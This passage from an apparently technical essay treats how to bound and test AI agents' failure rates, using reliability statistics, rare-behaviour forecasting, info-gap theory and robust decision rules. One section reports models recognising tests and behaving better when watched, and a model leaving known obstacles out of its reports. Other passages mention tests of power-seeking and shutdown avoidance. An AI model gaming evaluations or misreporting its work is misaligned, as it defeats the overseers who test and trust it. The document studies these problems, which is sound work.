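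Stronger conclusions require stronger prior beliefs. An observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed the claim beforehand. A good track record provides only limited support for such a belief. If a developer's last ten models all met the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will too, and the formula applies only if the new model is comparable to the old ones.

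Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use limited prior knowledge without specifying a full prior distribution. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the agent fails in at most one request in 10,000. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Salako (2025) derives such worst-case values for the probability that software will keep running without failure in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

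Suppose the firm will accept one failure in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. After n clean runs, the firm's confidence that the agent is acceptable is at least:

0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

With 3,000 clean runs, the firm's confidence that the true rate is within the target rises from 80% to 98%. The firm doesn't have to choose between a lognormal and a Weibull distribution to calculate this. But if the target is one in a million, and the firm starts out 80% confident that the true rate is at most one in 10 million, the same 3,000 runs raise its confidence that the target is met only to 80.04%.

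For self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reports that very demanding targets require very strong prior beliefs, justified by evidence from outside the tests. It suggests getting part of that evidence from safety subsystems that don't use machine learning.

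When tests may be correlated, a longer run of tests without failure can reduce confidence in the agent, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Suppose the firm is 90% confident that its agent fails independently in 1% of requests. It assigns the remaining 10% to a worse possibility, that the agent always fails in one office out of ten and never in the others. All the tests simulated the same office. An agent of the first kind has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, and one of the second kind has a 90% chance. After 300 passes, the firm's confidence in the first possibility should fall from 90% to 33%. The paper advises assessors to gather enough other evidence before they start testing.

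The method can also be used to calculate how much evidence from an old setting raises confidence in a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has completed 200 clean scenarios in its new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises the worst-case confidence from 84% to 90%, where it levels off. This limit depends on prior beliefs, including how confident the assessor is that the vehicle performs at least as well in the new setting as in the old one.

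A developer can also gather evidence after release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as problem-free use accumulates. For example, the firm could start the office agent with a few customers and small payments. This works less well if the model changes during the expansion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications rely on models from other companies, which may update them without notice.

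### When the tests don't resemble use

The bound of 3/n applies to requests like those in the tests. Customers may send a different mix. Let T(x) be the share of situation x in the tests, U(x) its share in use, and f(x) the agent's failure probability in that situation. If no situation is more than K times as common in use as in testing, then:

failure rate in use = Σ U(x) f(x) ≤ K × Σ T(x) f(x) ≤ K × 3/n

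Suppose forged approvals make up 2% of the tests but 10% of a customer's requests, and no other kind of request is as underrepresented. Then K is 5, and 3,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. The developer would need 15,000 clean runs to support a bound of 0.1%.

If K is unknown, there is no bound. For example, the agent might always fail when a supplier writes in a certain legal style, which appears in one test request in 10,000. That style has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests. A customer who works mostly with law firms might receive it in half of all requests, and the agent would then fail on at least half of that customer's requests despite its clean test record.

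A developer can limit K by choosing the tests deliberately. If there are 20 types of request and the tests cover each equally, no type can be more than 20 times as common in use as in testing, so K is at most 20. To support a failure rate of at most 0.1% for any mix of the types, the developer needs 60,000 clean runs, or 3,000 of each type. This is expensive but feasible. The result holds only if the list of types is complete and the tests of each type resemble the real requests of that type.

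No number of tests makes up for an incomplete list. If a share ε of use lies outside anything tested, the agent might fail every time there, so the worst-case failure rate is:

ε + (1 − ε) × (bound for the tested part)

The worst case is never less than ε. If 1% of the agent's requests are of a kind nobody tested, the worst case stays at 1% or more, whether the developer runs 3,000 tests or 3 billion. It may be very unlikely, but the tests provide no evidence about it. Finding out what customers ask, or blocking unfamiliar requests, is therefore more useful than repeating familiar tests.

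### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

The rule of three counts every clean run the same, although some may have come closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled output shows the behaviour being tested for. If that probability is one in 10,000, a single run will almost certainly look clean. A tester can still estimate the probability by sampling many outputs or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.

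The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases roughly linearly with the score once scores are high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

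Suppose a developer tests 900 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the tenth riskiest one in a million (10⁻⁶). The exponent therefore shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, between the riskiest of about 90 queries and the riskiest of 900. If the line continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
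|---|---|
| 90 | 1 in a million |
| 900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 9,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 90,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

The main experiments concerned instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, which the researchers divided into small test sets and larger simulated deployments. They made forecasts for two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all misuse settings, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72% were that close.

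The method underestimated the risk in 34% of misuse forecasts. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, did so in 72%. The researchers also tested misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to produce the misaligned choice. About 24% of these forecasts were too low.

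An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so this one is cautious. Still, the remaining errors can be large. The misuse forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average, though mostly for very small probabilities. A developer could multiply the forecast by a safety factor. If 86% of forecasts are within a factor of ten, at most 14% will still be too low after being multiplied by ten.

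Jones and colleagues also calculate the total risk when each query gets one response. It can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour, because small probabilities add up over many queries. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, while widely used models receive billions. The researchers expect the line to continue that far but couldn't test whether it does.

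The whole method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. Even without such changes, a small test set may contain no example of a rare type of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that a type with share ε is missing from m test queries but appears at least once in N deployment queries:

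(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a type of query makes up one query in 100,000, there is a 97% chance that it will be absent from 3,000 tests but appear at least once in a million uses. In that case, the ten highest test scores provide no information about that type, however well a line fits them.

Several 2026 papers make the estimates more precise. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of individual queries and uses extreme value theory to forecast the highest risk among many unseen queries. It randomly divided 7,725 harmful queries into test and deployment sets, so both sets had the same distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes more accurate estimates of single elicitation probabilities, which could be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. These improvements matter for very rare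 behaviours, but a developer can't use them to determine whether the test queries resemble real ones.

OpenAI addresses this question more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The company takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next response, and counts how often it misbehaves. The method predicted misbehaviour rates in actual use for four GPT-5-series releases. For categories whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was substantially more accurate than the baselines. The researchers made their GPT-5.4 predictions without knowing the outcome.

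The method keeps K low because the test requests come from real use, but it needs many conversations to detect rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution as failures become rarer, and proposes searching for severe failures while estimating their probability under a stated distribution of prompts. The result then depends on how well that distribution matches what users write.

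### Systems that recognise tests

All these methods assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in an otherwise identical real situation. An agent that can tell the two apart might behave differently in each. Suppose the office agent recognises 90% of test requests as tests and is especially careful with them. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%, provided those 300 are typical of real requests. If it recognises every test, the tests cover none of its real use, so the share ε is 100% and there is no bound.

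A safety margin may be especially vulnerable to the agent recognising a test, because high-pressure tests are probably the easiest to recognise. A real supplier rarely threatens to stop deliveries just when the manager demands results and nobody can reach the approver. If the agent becomes suspicious at pressure 8 and therefore behaves better, its measured onset level will be too high.

Some experimental evidence supports this effect. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes Anthropic's tests of the model before its release in September 2025. The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested about 13% of the time. Researchers also found internal patterns related to fake or suspicious content, which became active when they gave the model a series of emails designed to provoke blackmail. When they suppressed such patterns, the model mentioned tests much less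 often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, but it could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the low rates of deception in its tests.

The problem has persisted in newer models. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It tells readers to consider the test results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests. The update also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it.

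According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, though the newer one was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Similar scores could mean that the models are about equally safe, or that the newer one is less safe but better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. His prediction goes further than the quoted finding, since a model could also show more signs of awareness because it mentions its suspicions more often.

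Developers have tried to measure or correct for the effect. The simplest way is to count how often a model mentions being tested, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't express. Suppressing the internal patterns, as Anthropic did, gives a second failure rate, and a cautious developer would use the higher of the two. But researchers can't be sure they have found all the relevant patterns, and suppressing them might change the model's behaviour in unrelated ways.

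The third way is to make the tests more realistic. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use. This is more reassuring than a low rate in tests alone, because the difference between the two rates is what matters. If the office agent suspects a test in 5% of simulated requests and 5% of real ones, its suspicions are less likely to bias the results. OpenAI also tests agents this way. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misalignment as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

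The developer of the office agent could similarly replay last year's payment disputes with each new version. That would give a fairly realistic estimate of how often the agent fails under the pressure customers have already experienced. To test beyond that pressure, the developer would have to rewrite the disputes with a shorter deadline or a harsher threat. The more the developer changes them, the more easily the agent may recognise the test.

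## Info-gap analysis: how much error a margin tolerates

The developer of the office agent estimated an expected pressure of 4 and an onset level of 10, but tests can't fully reveal how far off these estimates are. In an info-gap analysis, the developer calculates how wrong the estimates could be before the agent might fail, without assuming how wrong they are. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed the method. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, it grew out of work on mechanical reliability, and researchers have since applied it in fields such as conservation, medicine and finance.

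### Estimate, horizon and requirement

The analyst starts with a best estimate, here the pair 4 and 10, and defines a family of sets of possible values around it. Each set is indexed by a number h, called the horizon of uncertainty. Ben-Haim (2004), in *Uncertainty, Probability and Information-gaps*, gives two axioms for these sets. When h is zero, the set contains only the estimate, and as h grows, each set contains all the smaller ones. Nobody has to know the true value of h, and there is usually no largest set.

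The analyst also needs a performance requirement. For the office agent, the onset level must not fall below the pressure. The robustness of a decision is then the largest horizon at which every value in the set still meets the requirement:

robustness = max { h : the requirement holds for every value in U(h) }

Here U(h) is the set of possible values at horizon h.

The sets contain no probabilities, so an info-gap set of pressures from 2 to 6 doesn't specify how often any value occurs. It differs from a uniform distribution over the same range, which would imply that half of all requests exceed 4. Ben-Haim (2010) describes an info-gap model as less informative than any probability distribution because it is consistent with infinitely many of them.

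### What a factor of 2.5 tolerates

Suppose each estimate may be off by a proportion h. In the worst case, the pressure is 4(1 + h) and the onset level is 10(1 − h). The requirement becomes:

10(1 − h) ≥ 4(1 + h)

6 ≥ 14h

h ≤ 3/7 ≈ 0.43

At h = 3/7, the pressure and the onset level are both about 5.7, so the factor of 2.5 tolerates errors of up to about 43% in both estimates at once. If only one estimate is wrong, the factor tolerates an onset level 60% lower than the tests indicated or a pressure 150% higher than customers described.

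The same steps work for any agent. If F is the safety factor, the requirement is F(1 − h) ≥ 1 + h, which gives:

required factor = (1 + h) / (1 − h)

| Error to tolerate in both estimates | Required factor | Onset level the office agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 43% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 3 | 12 |
| 90% | 19 | 76 |
| 100% | No finite factor | None is enough |

The factor doubles between 20% and 50%, then grows more than sixfold between 50% and 90%. At 100%, the set includes an onset level of zero, so the agent might break its rules without any pressure, and no margin protects against that.

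Conversely, a factor F tolerates an error of up to (F − 1)/(F + 1). The scaffold's factor of 4 tolerates errors of up to 60%, and the aircraft factor of 1.5 tolerates errors of up to 20%. If the firm knew only that the office agent had passed every test up to pressure 8, it could count on a factor of at least 2 and an error tolerance of at least 33%.

The method can also be applied to a probability distribution. Suppose the firm can accept a failure probability of 1%, and the reliability calculation gave 0.4%. If both quantities are normally distributed, their standard deviations could be about 15% larger than the assumed 1 and 2 before the failure probability exceeded 1%, which is a small allowance given that the developer made up both values.

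### How the choice of units changes the answer

The 43% depends on measuring errors as percentages. If the developer measures them in levels of pressure instead, the requirement is 10 − h ≥ 4 + h, and the agent tolerates an error of up to 3 levels in each estimate. Which design appears safer can depend on which measure is used. Suppose the developer also offers a simpler agent with an onset level of only 5, but restricts it to small, routine invoices, where the expected pressure is 1.

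| | Office agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pressure | 4 | 1 |
| Onset level | 10 | 5 |
| Tolerated error as a percentage | 43% | 67% |
| Tolerated error in levels | 3 | 2 |

The restricted agent looks safer when errors are measured in percentages, and the office agent looks safer when they are measured in levels. The right measure depends on how the errors arise. If customers tend to understate every pressure by the same share, percentages fit better. If they tend to forget something that adds two levels wherever it occurs, such as an approver's holiday, levels fit better. Since pressure has no established scale, the developer can't easily find out which is the case. The percentages also depend on the numbers used to label the levels. If those numbers were squared, the same agent would tolerate errors of 72%.

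Percentages also treat the two estimates unequally. If the tested onset level is ten times too high, the error is 90%, but if the expected pressure is ten times too low, the error is 900%. A developer could instead allow each estimate to be wrong by a multiple k. The requirement becomes 10/k ≥ 4k, so the office agent's margin tolerates a k of up to about 1.58. The required factor is k², so tenfold errors in both estimates require a factor of 100, which has the same form as the toxicologists' 10 times 10. The required factor never becomes infinite, because dividing the onset level by a multiple can't reduce it to zero.

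An analyst can also give the estimates different weights. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, does this for an investment portfolio, where some assets vary more than others. Each set is an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent, stretched in the directions where larger errors are expected. If the developer applies this formula to the office agent and stretches the ellipse twice as far for the onset level as for the pressure, the robustness is:

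6 / √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.68

This is exactly the reliability index calculated earlier. The reliability engineer then assumes a normal distribution to get a probability of 0.4%, while the info-gap analyst stops at 2.68 and avoids a doubtful assumption about the tail. But the info-gap analyst still has to judge how variable each quantity is, because the weights of 2 and 1 came from the same guesses about spread.

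### Good enough instead of best

Ben-Haim's method is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a good enough outcome instead of the best one. *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) illustrates it with a foraging animal. The animal dies if its net energy loss exceeds a critical level, so it should choose a strategy that makes such a loss unlikely, even if another would yield more food on average.

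The same reasoning applies when the firm chooses between two versions of its agent. Suppose the pressure is known to be 4. The current version has an onset level of 8, and the firm knows it well. The new version has an estimated onset level of 12 but has hardly been used, so the developer lets the possible error in that estimate grow three times as fast. The table shows the smallest margin each version could have at each horizon.

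| Horizon of uncertainty | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 |

If the estimates are right, the new version's margin is 8, which is 4 levels better than the current version's. But that margin of 8 has no robustness, because any unfavourable error reduces it. If the firm only needs a margin that isn't negative, the current version is more robust, because it meets that requirement up to a horizon of 4 and the new version only up to 2.67. If the firm needs a margin of at least 3, the new version is more robust, with a horizon of 1.67 compared with 1 for the current version.

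*Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma. The answer depends on what the decision maker needs, so no general rule can favor or reject the new option. AI developers face the dilemma at every release, because a new model usually scores better in tests but has a shorter track record. However, the analysis doesn't determine how much faster the new version's possible error grows. The developer has to choose that ratio, and if it had been 1.5 instead of 3, the new version would have been the better choice in both cases.

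### Whether the method is a maximin model

At the end of 2006, the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich began a campaign against the spread of info-gap theory in Australia, because he considered the theory fundamentally flawed. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls it a "voodoo decision theory". He also argues that the method isn't new, because it is a simple case of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The statistician Abraham Wald formulated maximin in the 1940s.

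His proof treats the analysis as a game against nature. The developer names a horizon h, and nature then picks the worst pair of values in the set. The developer's payoff is h if the agent still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. For the office agent, any h up to 3/7 guarantees a payoff of h, and any larger h yields zero. The best guaranteed payoff is therefore 3/7, which is the info-gap robustness. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compares three decision methods, supports Sniedovich by showing that under mild conditions the info-gap solution coincides with a minimax solution, the equivalent of maximin for losses.

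Ben-Haim replies that the two strategies can lead to different decisions. He says that someone who uses maximin must first decide how large the errors could be. If the firm in the last example set the horizon at 1, it would choose the new version, whose worst margin is 5, compared with 3 for the current version. A firm that needs only a nonnegative margin and wants to tolerate as much error as possible would choose the current version. Ben-Haim grants that an outside observer can always describe either choice in terms of the other strategy. Sniedovich answers that maximin doesn't require a fixed horizon, since the decision maker can choose the horizon too, as in his game.

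Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, as Ben-Haim largely concedes. Info-gap theory is therefore less original than Ben-Haim has claimed, but the office agent's 3/7 is correct whatever the method is called. Ben-Haim's distinction is still useful in practice because the two approaches start from different information. The firm knows that it doesn't want unapproved payments, but not how large the error in an interview with a customer could be.

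### Whether a local analysis suits deep uncertainty

Sniedovich's other criticism, which matters more for AI, is that an info-gap analysis expands outward from the estimate only until it reaches the first failure. Nothing beyond that point, a region Sniedovich calls the "No Man's Land", affects the result. The office agent's robustness is 43% whether the real pressure could reach 8 or 800. Ben-Haim himself says the estimate may be little more than a guess under severe uncertainty, so there is no reason to expect the truth to be close to it. Sniedovich compares the method to a treasure hunt across Australia that searches only around Melbourne because of a rumour.

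Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, adds that engineers and mathematicians have long used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", for small disturbances around a known value. Ben-Haim studied such a case in one of his early examples, about thin metal shells that buckle because their shape deviates slightly from the design. The designer of a shell knows the intended shape exactly, but the developer based the expected pressure of 4 on a few conversations.

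The objection is clearest when an agent's behavior doesn't simply worsen as pressure rises. Suppose one agent misbehaves only between pressures 6 and 6.5, where a dispute looks like ordinary business, and another misbehaves at every pressure from 6 upwards. If the expected pressure is 4, both tolerate a 50% error in that estimate, so the analysis rates them as equally robust, even though only the first would be safe at a real pressure of 20. The first agent is plausible, since some models have behaved better under heavier pressure in experiments.

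Ben-Haim calls Sniedovich's criticism tendentious and says it misses the point, because the sets expand without limit and so the analysis isn't confined to a neighbourhood chosen in advance. Large robustness justifies confidence over a wide range of errors, while small robustness justifies it only close to the estimate, and the analyst can see from the result which is the case. Ben-Haim also points out that a worst case must be meaningful to be useful, and that including everything the laws of science allow can be uselessly conservative.

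This reply succeeds for a limited claim. If both estimates are within 43% of the truth, the office agent meets the requirement, whatever the true values are. But the analysis provides no evidence that the estimates are that accurate. A firm that reads "robust to 43% error" as "probably safe" is assuming that the error is probably no larger than 43%, and under deep uncertainty it has no basis for that assumption.

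Sniedovich's alternative is to examine the whole range of possible values, or at least a representative sample. This is hard for the office agent because the pressure scale has no upper limit, so no agent could pass at every level, and a representative sample would require the complete list of situations that developers lack. Developers can modestly improve the analysis by repeating it from several starting points. If the expected pressure is 2, the agent tolerates errors of 67%, and if it is 8, only 11%. When informed people disagree about whether the expected pressure is 2, 4 or 8, reporting all three results is more honest than reporting only the 43% for 4. Tests at levels beyond the first failure would also show whether the agent's behaviour improves again.

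### When robustness stands in for probability

Ben-Haim (2014) proves in *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* that, under certain conditions, the more robust option is also the one more likely to succeed. The decision maker could then choose that option without knowing any probabilities. This result would answer much of the criticism if it applied widely.

The theorem covers cases where a single uncertain number decides the outcome and moving that number in one direction never improves the outcome. The info-gap sets must also be "coherent" with the true probability distribution. Roughly, if one option is more variable than another, the sets must reflect that. Coherence is automatic if neither the sets nor the distribution depends on which option is chosen.

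For a single agent, the conditions can be reasonable. The errors in the two estimates combine into one number, the ratio of true to estimated pressure divided by the ratio of true to estimated onset level. The agent meets the requirement as long as this number is no larger than the safety factor. The firm can raise the factor by letting the agent report a missed deadline without consequences, which lowers the estimated pressure. If the combined error keeps the same distribution after this change, the higher factor can't reduce the chance of success, whatever that distribution is. A developer therefore has a sound reason to prefer a larger margin, even without failure statistics.

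The tolerated error is a less reliable basis for comparing different agents. The second agent from the reliability calculation had a calculated failure rate about seven times that of the office agent, because its onset level varied more. Yet it looks more robust here, because its factor of 3 tolerates errors of 50%, compared with 43% for the office agent. The percentages are misleading because they count a relative error of a given size equally for both agents. Weighting the errors by their standard deviations ranks the agents correctly, but a developer who knows those standard deviations already has much of what a reliability calculation needs.

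Ben-Haim acknowledges that greater robustness doesn't always mean a greater probability of success. He explains that competition can select a coherent model even when nobody knows the distribution, because animals or investors whose habits happen to match the real uncertainty survive more often than others. A similar process might work for small payments, where a firm sees many disputes and can adjust its allowances after each mistake. It can't work for a failure that must never happen even once, because selection depends on some competitors failing.

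Even where the theorem applies, it only ranks the options. Ben-Haim notes that even the best option might have a very small probability of success. In another paper from the same year, Ben-Haim (2011) argues that preferring robust options requires no probabilistic assumptions, but adds that he doesn't consider all of his arguments incontrovertible.

### Deciding how much error to demand

No published work appears to apply info-gap analysis to safety margins for AI behaviour. The closest is *Evaluation of Neural Network Robust Reliability Using Information-Gap Theory* (Pierce, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2006), which trained small neural networks and then used an info-gap model to measure how they responded to uncertainty in their input data. Errors in numerical inputs are much easier to express as a distance than the difference between two angry suppliers an AI might deal with. *The coordination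 gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes a related method, Robust Decision Making, for AI governance. It addresses whether policies and institutions keep working when their assumptions fail, but not how far to test a model.

An evaluator could still use the method today, because it needs only two estimates and a requirement. Its main benefit is replacing the vague question of whether a factor is large enough with the more specific question of whether the estimates could be wrong by a given percentage. People who know the customers can discuss whether the real pressure might be 43% above what the interviews suggested much more easily than whether 2.5 is a good number. The calculation also shows when a demand is unrealistic. A regulator who asked for protection against errors of 90% would be asking for a factor of 19, and few developers could test that far.

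The method doesn't determine how much error the firm should protect against. Ben-Haim calls "how robust is robust enough?" an important value judgement. The judgement depends partly on the stakes. A firm might accept 43% for invoices of a few hundred dollars but not for transfers that could bankrupt it.

Past errors can inform the judgement too. In PropensityBench, for example, harmless-sounding tool names lowered the average pressure level at failure by about 41% for GPT-4o and by half for Claude Sonnet 4. These averages are not onset levels, but they suggest that errors of this size are realistic. If the office agent's onset level fell by half, to 5, the margin would tolerate underestimating the pressure by only one level. A developer who compared predicted and actual results for each release would gradually learn how large such errors usually are, although the next error could still be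 larger than any before it.

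## Choosing a margin with robust decision rules

An info-gap analysis shows how much error a margin tolerates, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the agent. Other robust decision methods compare the options directly. They need a list of options, a list of situations the agent might meet (called states), and a payoff for each combination. Some also need rough limits on each state's probability.

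### The release table

Suppose the developer has a new version of the office agent and still expects a pressure of 4. The developer could test it up to pressure 6, 1.5 times the expected level, and release it with full permissions. It could instead test the agent up to pressure 10, 2.5 times the expected level, and release it with restricted permissions, so that the agent can pay only known suppliers and only small amounts. The developer could also withhold the agent. The payoffs below are invented and assume that the agent passes its tests.

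| Option | Pressure as expected | Pressure twice as high | Untested kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, tested to 1.5 times | 10 | 4 | −100 |
| Restricted release, tested to 2.5 times | 6 | 5 | −8 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger testing margin helps only in the middle column, because pressure doubles to 8 there, which is beyond the first test's range but within the second's. Neither test covers the last column, so the difference between −100 and −8 comes from the permissions. A developer who tested to 2.5 times the expected pressure but granted full permissions could also lose 100.

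### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, the developer finds the lowest payoff of each option and chooses the option whose lowest payoff is highest:

choose a to maximise min over s of u(a, s)

Here u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in state s. The options' lowest payoffs are −100, −8 and 0, so the developer withholds the agent. Since only the worst payoff counts, the developer would do so even if a release earned 10 million at the expected pressure. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* states that Wald adapted this rule from John von Neumann's game theory and that info-gap analysis is a special case of it.

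Leonard Savage's minimax regret, from 1951, also takes missed benefits into account. The regret of an option in a given state is the difference between the best payoff available in that state and the payoff of that option. The developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

choose a to minimise max over s of [max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)]

At the expected pressure, the best available payoff is 10, so restricted release has a regret of 4 and withholding a regret of 10.

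| Option | As expected | Twice as high | Untested kind | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Restricted release | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Withhold | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The developer therefore chooses restricted release. If payoffs grow in proportion to the number of customers, giving the restricted agent to only five out of seven customers would lower the largest regret further, from 8 to about 5.7.

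### Maxmin expected utility

Neither rule uses probabilities, so a developer who thinks an untested kind of pressure is very unlikely can't use that judgement. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) gave a foundation to a rule for people who can narrow down the probabilities but can't settle on a single distribution.

Gilboa and Schmeidler begin with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this, because black and red would both need a probability below one half in the second urn. They suggest that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff.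 Someone who thinks the second urn holds between 40 and 60 black balls would value a $100 bet on either colour at $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

In symbols, with C as the ambiguity set and E_P as the expected payoff under distribution P, the rule is:

choose a to maximise min over P in C of E_P[u(a, s)]

Suppose the developer is sure that the probability of an untested kind of pressure is at most 5%, but has no idea how to divide the rest between the other two states. The worst distribution for either kind of release then puts 5% on the untested kind and 95% on doubled pressure:

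full release: 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2

restricted release: 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 8 = 4.35

Withholding yields 0, so the developer chooses restricted release. For any cap c, the worst expected payoff of restricted release is 5 − 13c, which falls below zero once c passes 5/13, or about 38%. To choose restricted release over withholding, the developer only needs to be confident that the probability is below about 38%.

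The choice between full and restricted release is harder. Suppose the developer also knows that doubled pressure is no more likely than the expected pressure. Full release is then best if the cap is below about 1.6%, and restricted release is better above that. The developer would have great difficulty using tests to establish a probability that small for a kind of pressure nobody has tried.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

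Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to losses, often in problems with many variables. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the general form:

choose x to minimise max over P in the ambiguity set of E_P[loss(x, Z)]

Here x is the decision and Z is the set of uncertain quantities. If a loss is a negative payoff, the calculation is the same as for maxmin expected utility. The field's main contributions are practical ways to build the ambiguity set and compute the answer.

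Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach in 1958. He studied a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Cantelli's inequality similarly covers the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance. Such sets always include some implausible distributions, which helps explain why the inequality required an onset level of 2,240. Many analysts therefore start from a reference distribution, usually the observed data, and include every distribution within a chosen distance of it, called the radius.

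Suppose the developer's reference distribution assigns 80% probability to the expected pressure, 19% to doubled pressure and 1% to an untested kind. The radius is the amount of probability that could be assigned to the wrong outcome. In the worst case, that whole amount moves from the expected pressure to the untested kind.

| Radius, in percentage points | Full release | Restricted release | Choice |
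|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.76 | 5.67 | Full release |
| 2 | 5.56 | 5.39 | Full release |
| 5 | 2.26 | 4.97 | Restricted release |
| 45 | −41.74 | −0.63 | Withhold |

As data accumulate, an analyst can shrink the radius until the method gives the same answer as an ordinary expected-payoff calculation. This works for pressures that occur regularly in offices, but the developer could collect records for years without learning how the agent would respond to an untested kind. *New Perspectives on Statistical Decisions Under Ambiguity* (Stoye, 2012) covers similar cases in statistics, where ambiguity doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

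A set of probabilities can also be so wide that evidence fails to narrow it. Suppose the developer allows any probability from 0 to 100% that the agent has a hidden weakness. A month of clean records lowers every probability between those extremes, but the updated set still covers the whole range. If the set stops at 5%, evidence that is twice as likely without the weakness lowers the cap to about 2.6%. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) proposes giving each distribution a weight, so that those that predict badly can lose influence without being excluded in advance.

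### Why the rules disagree

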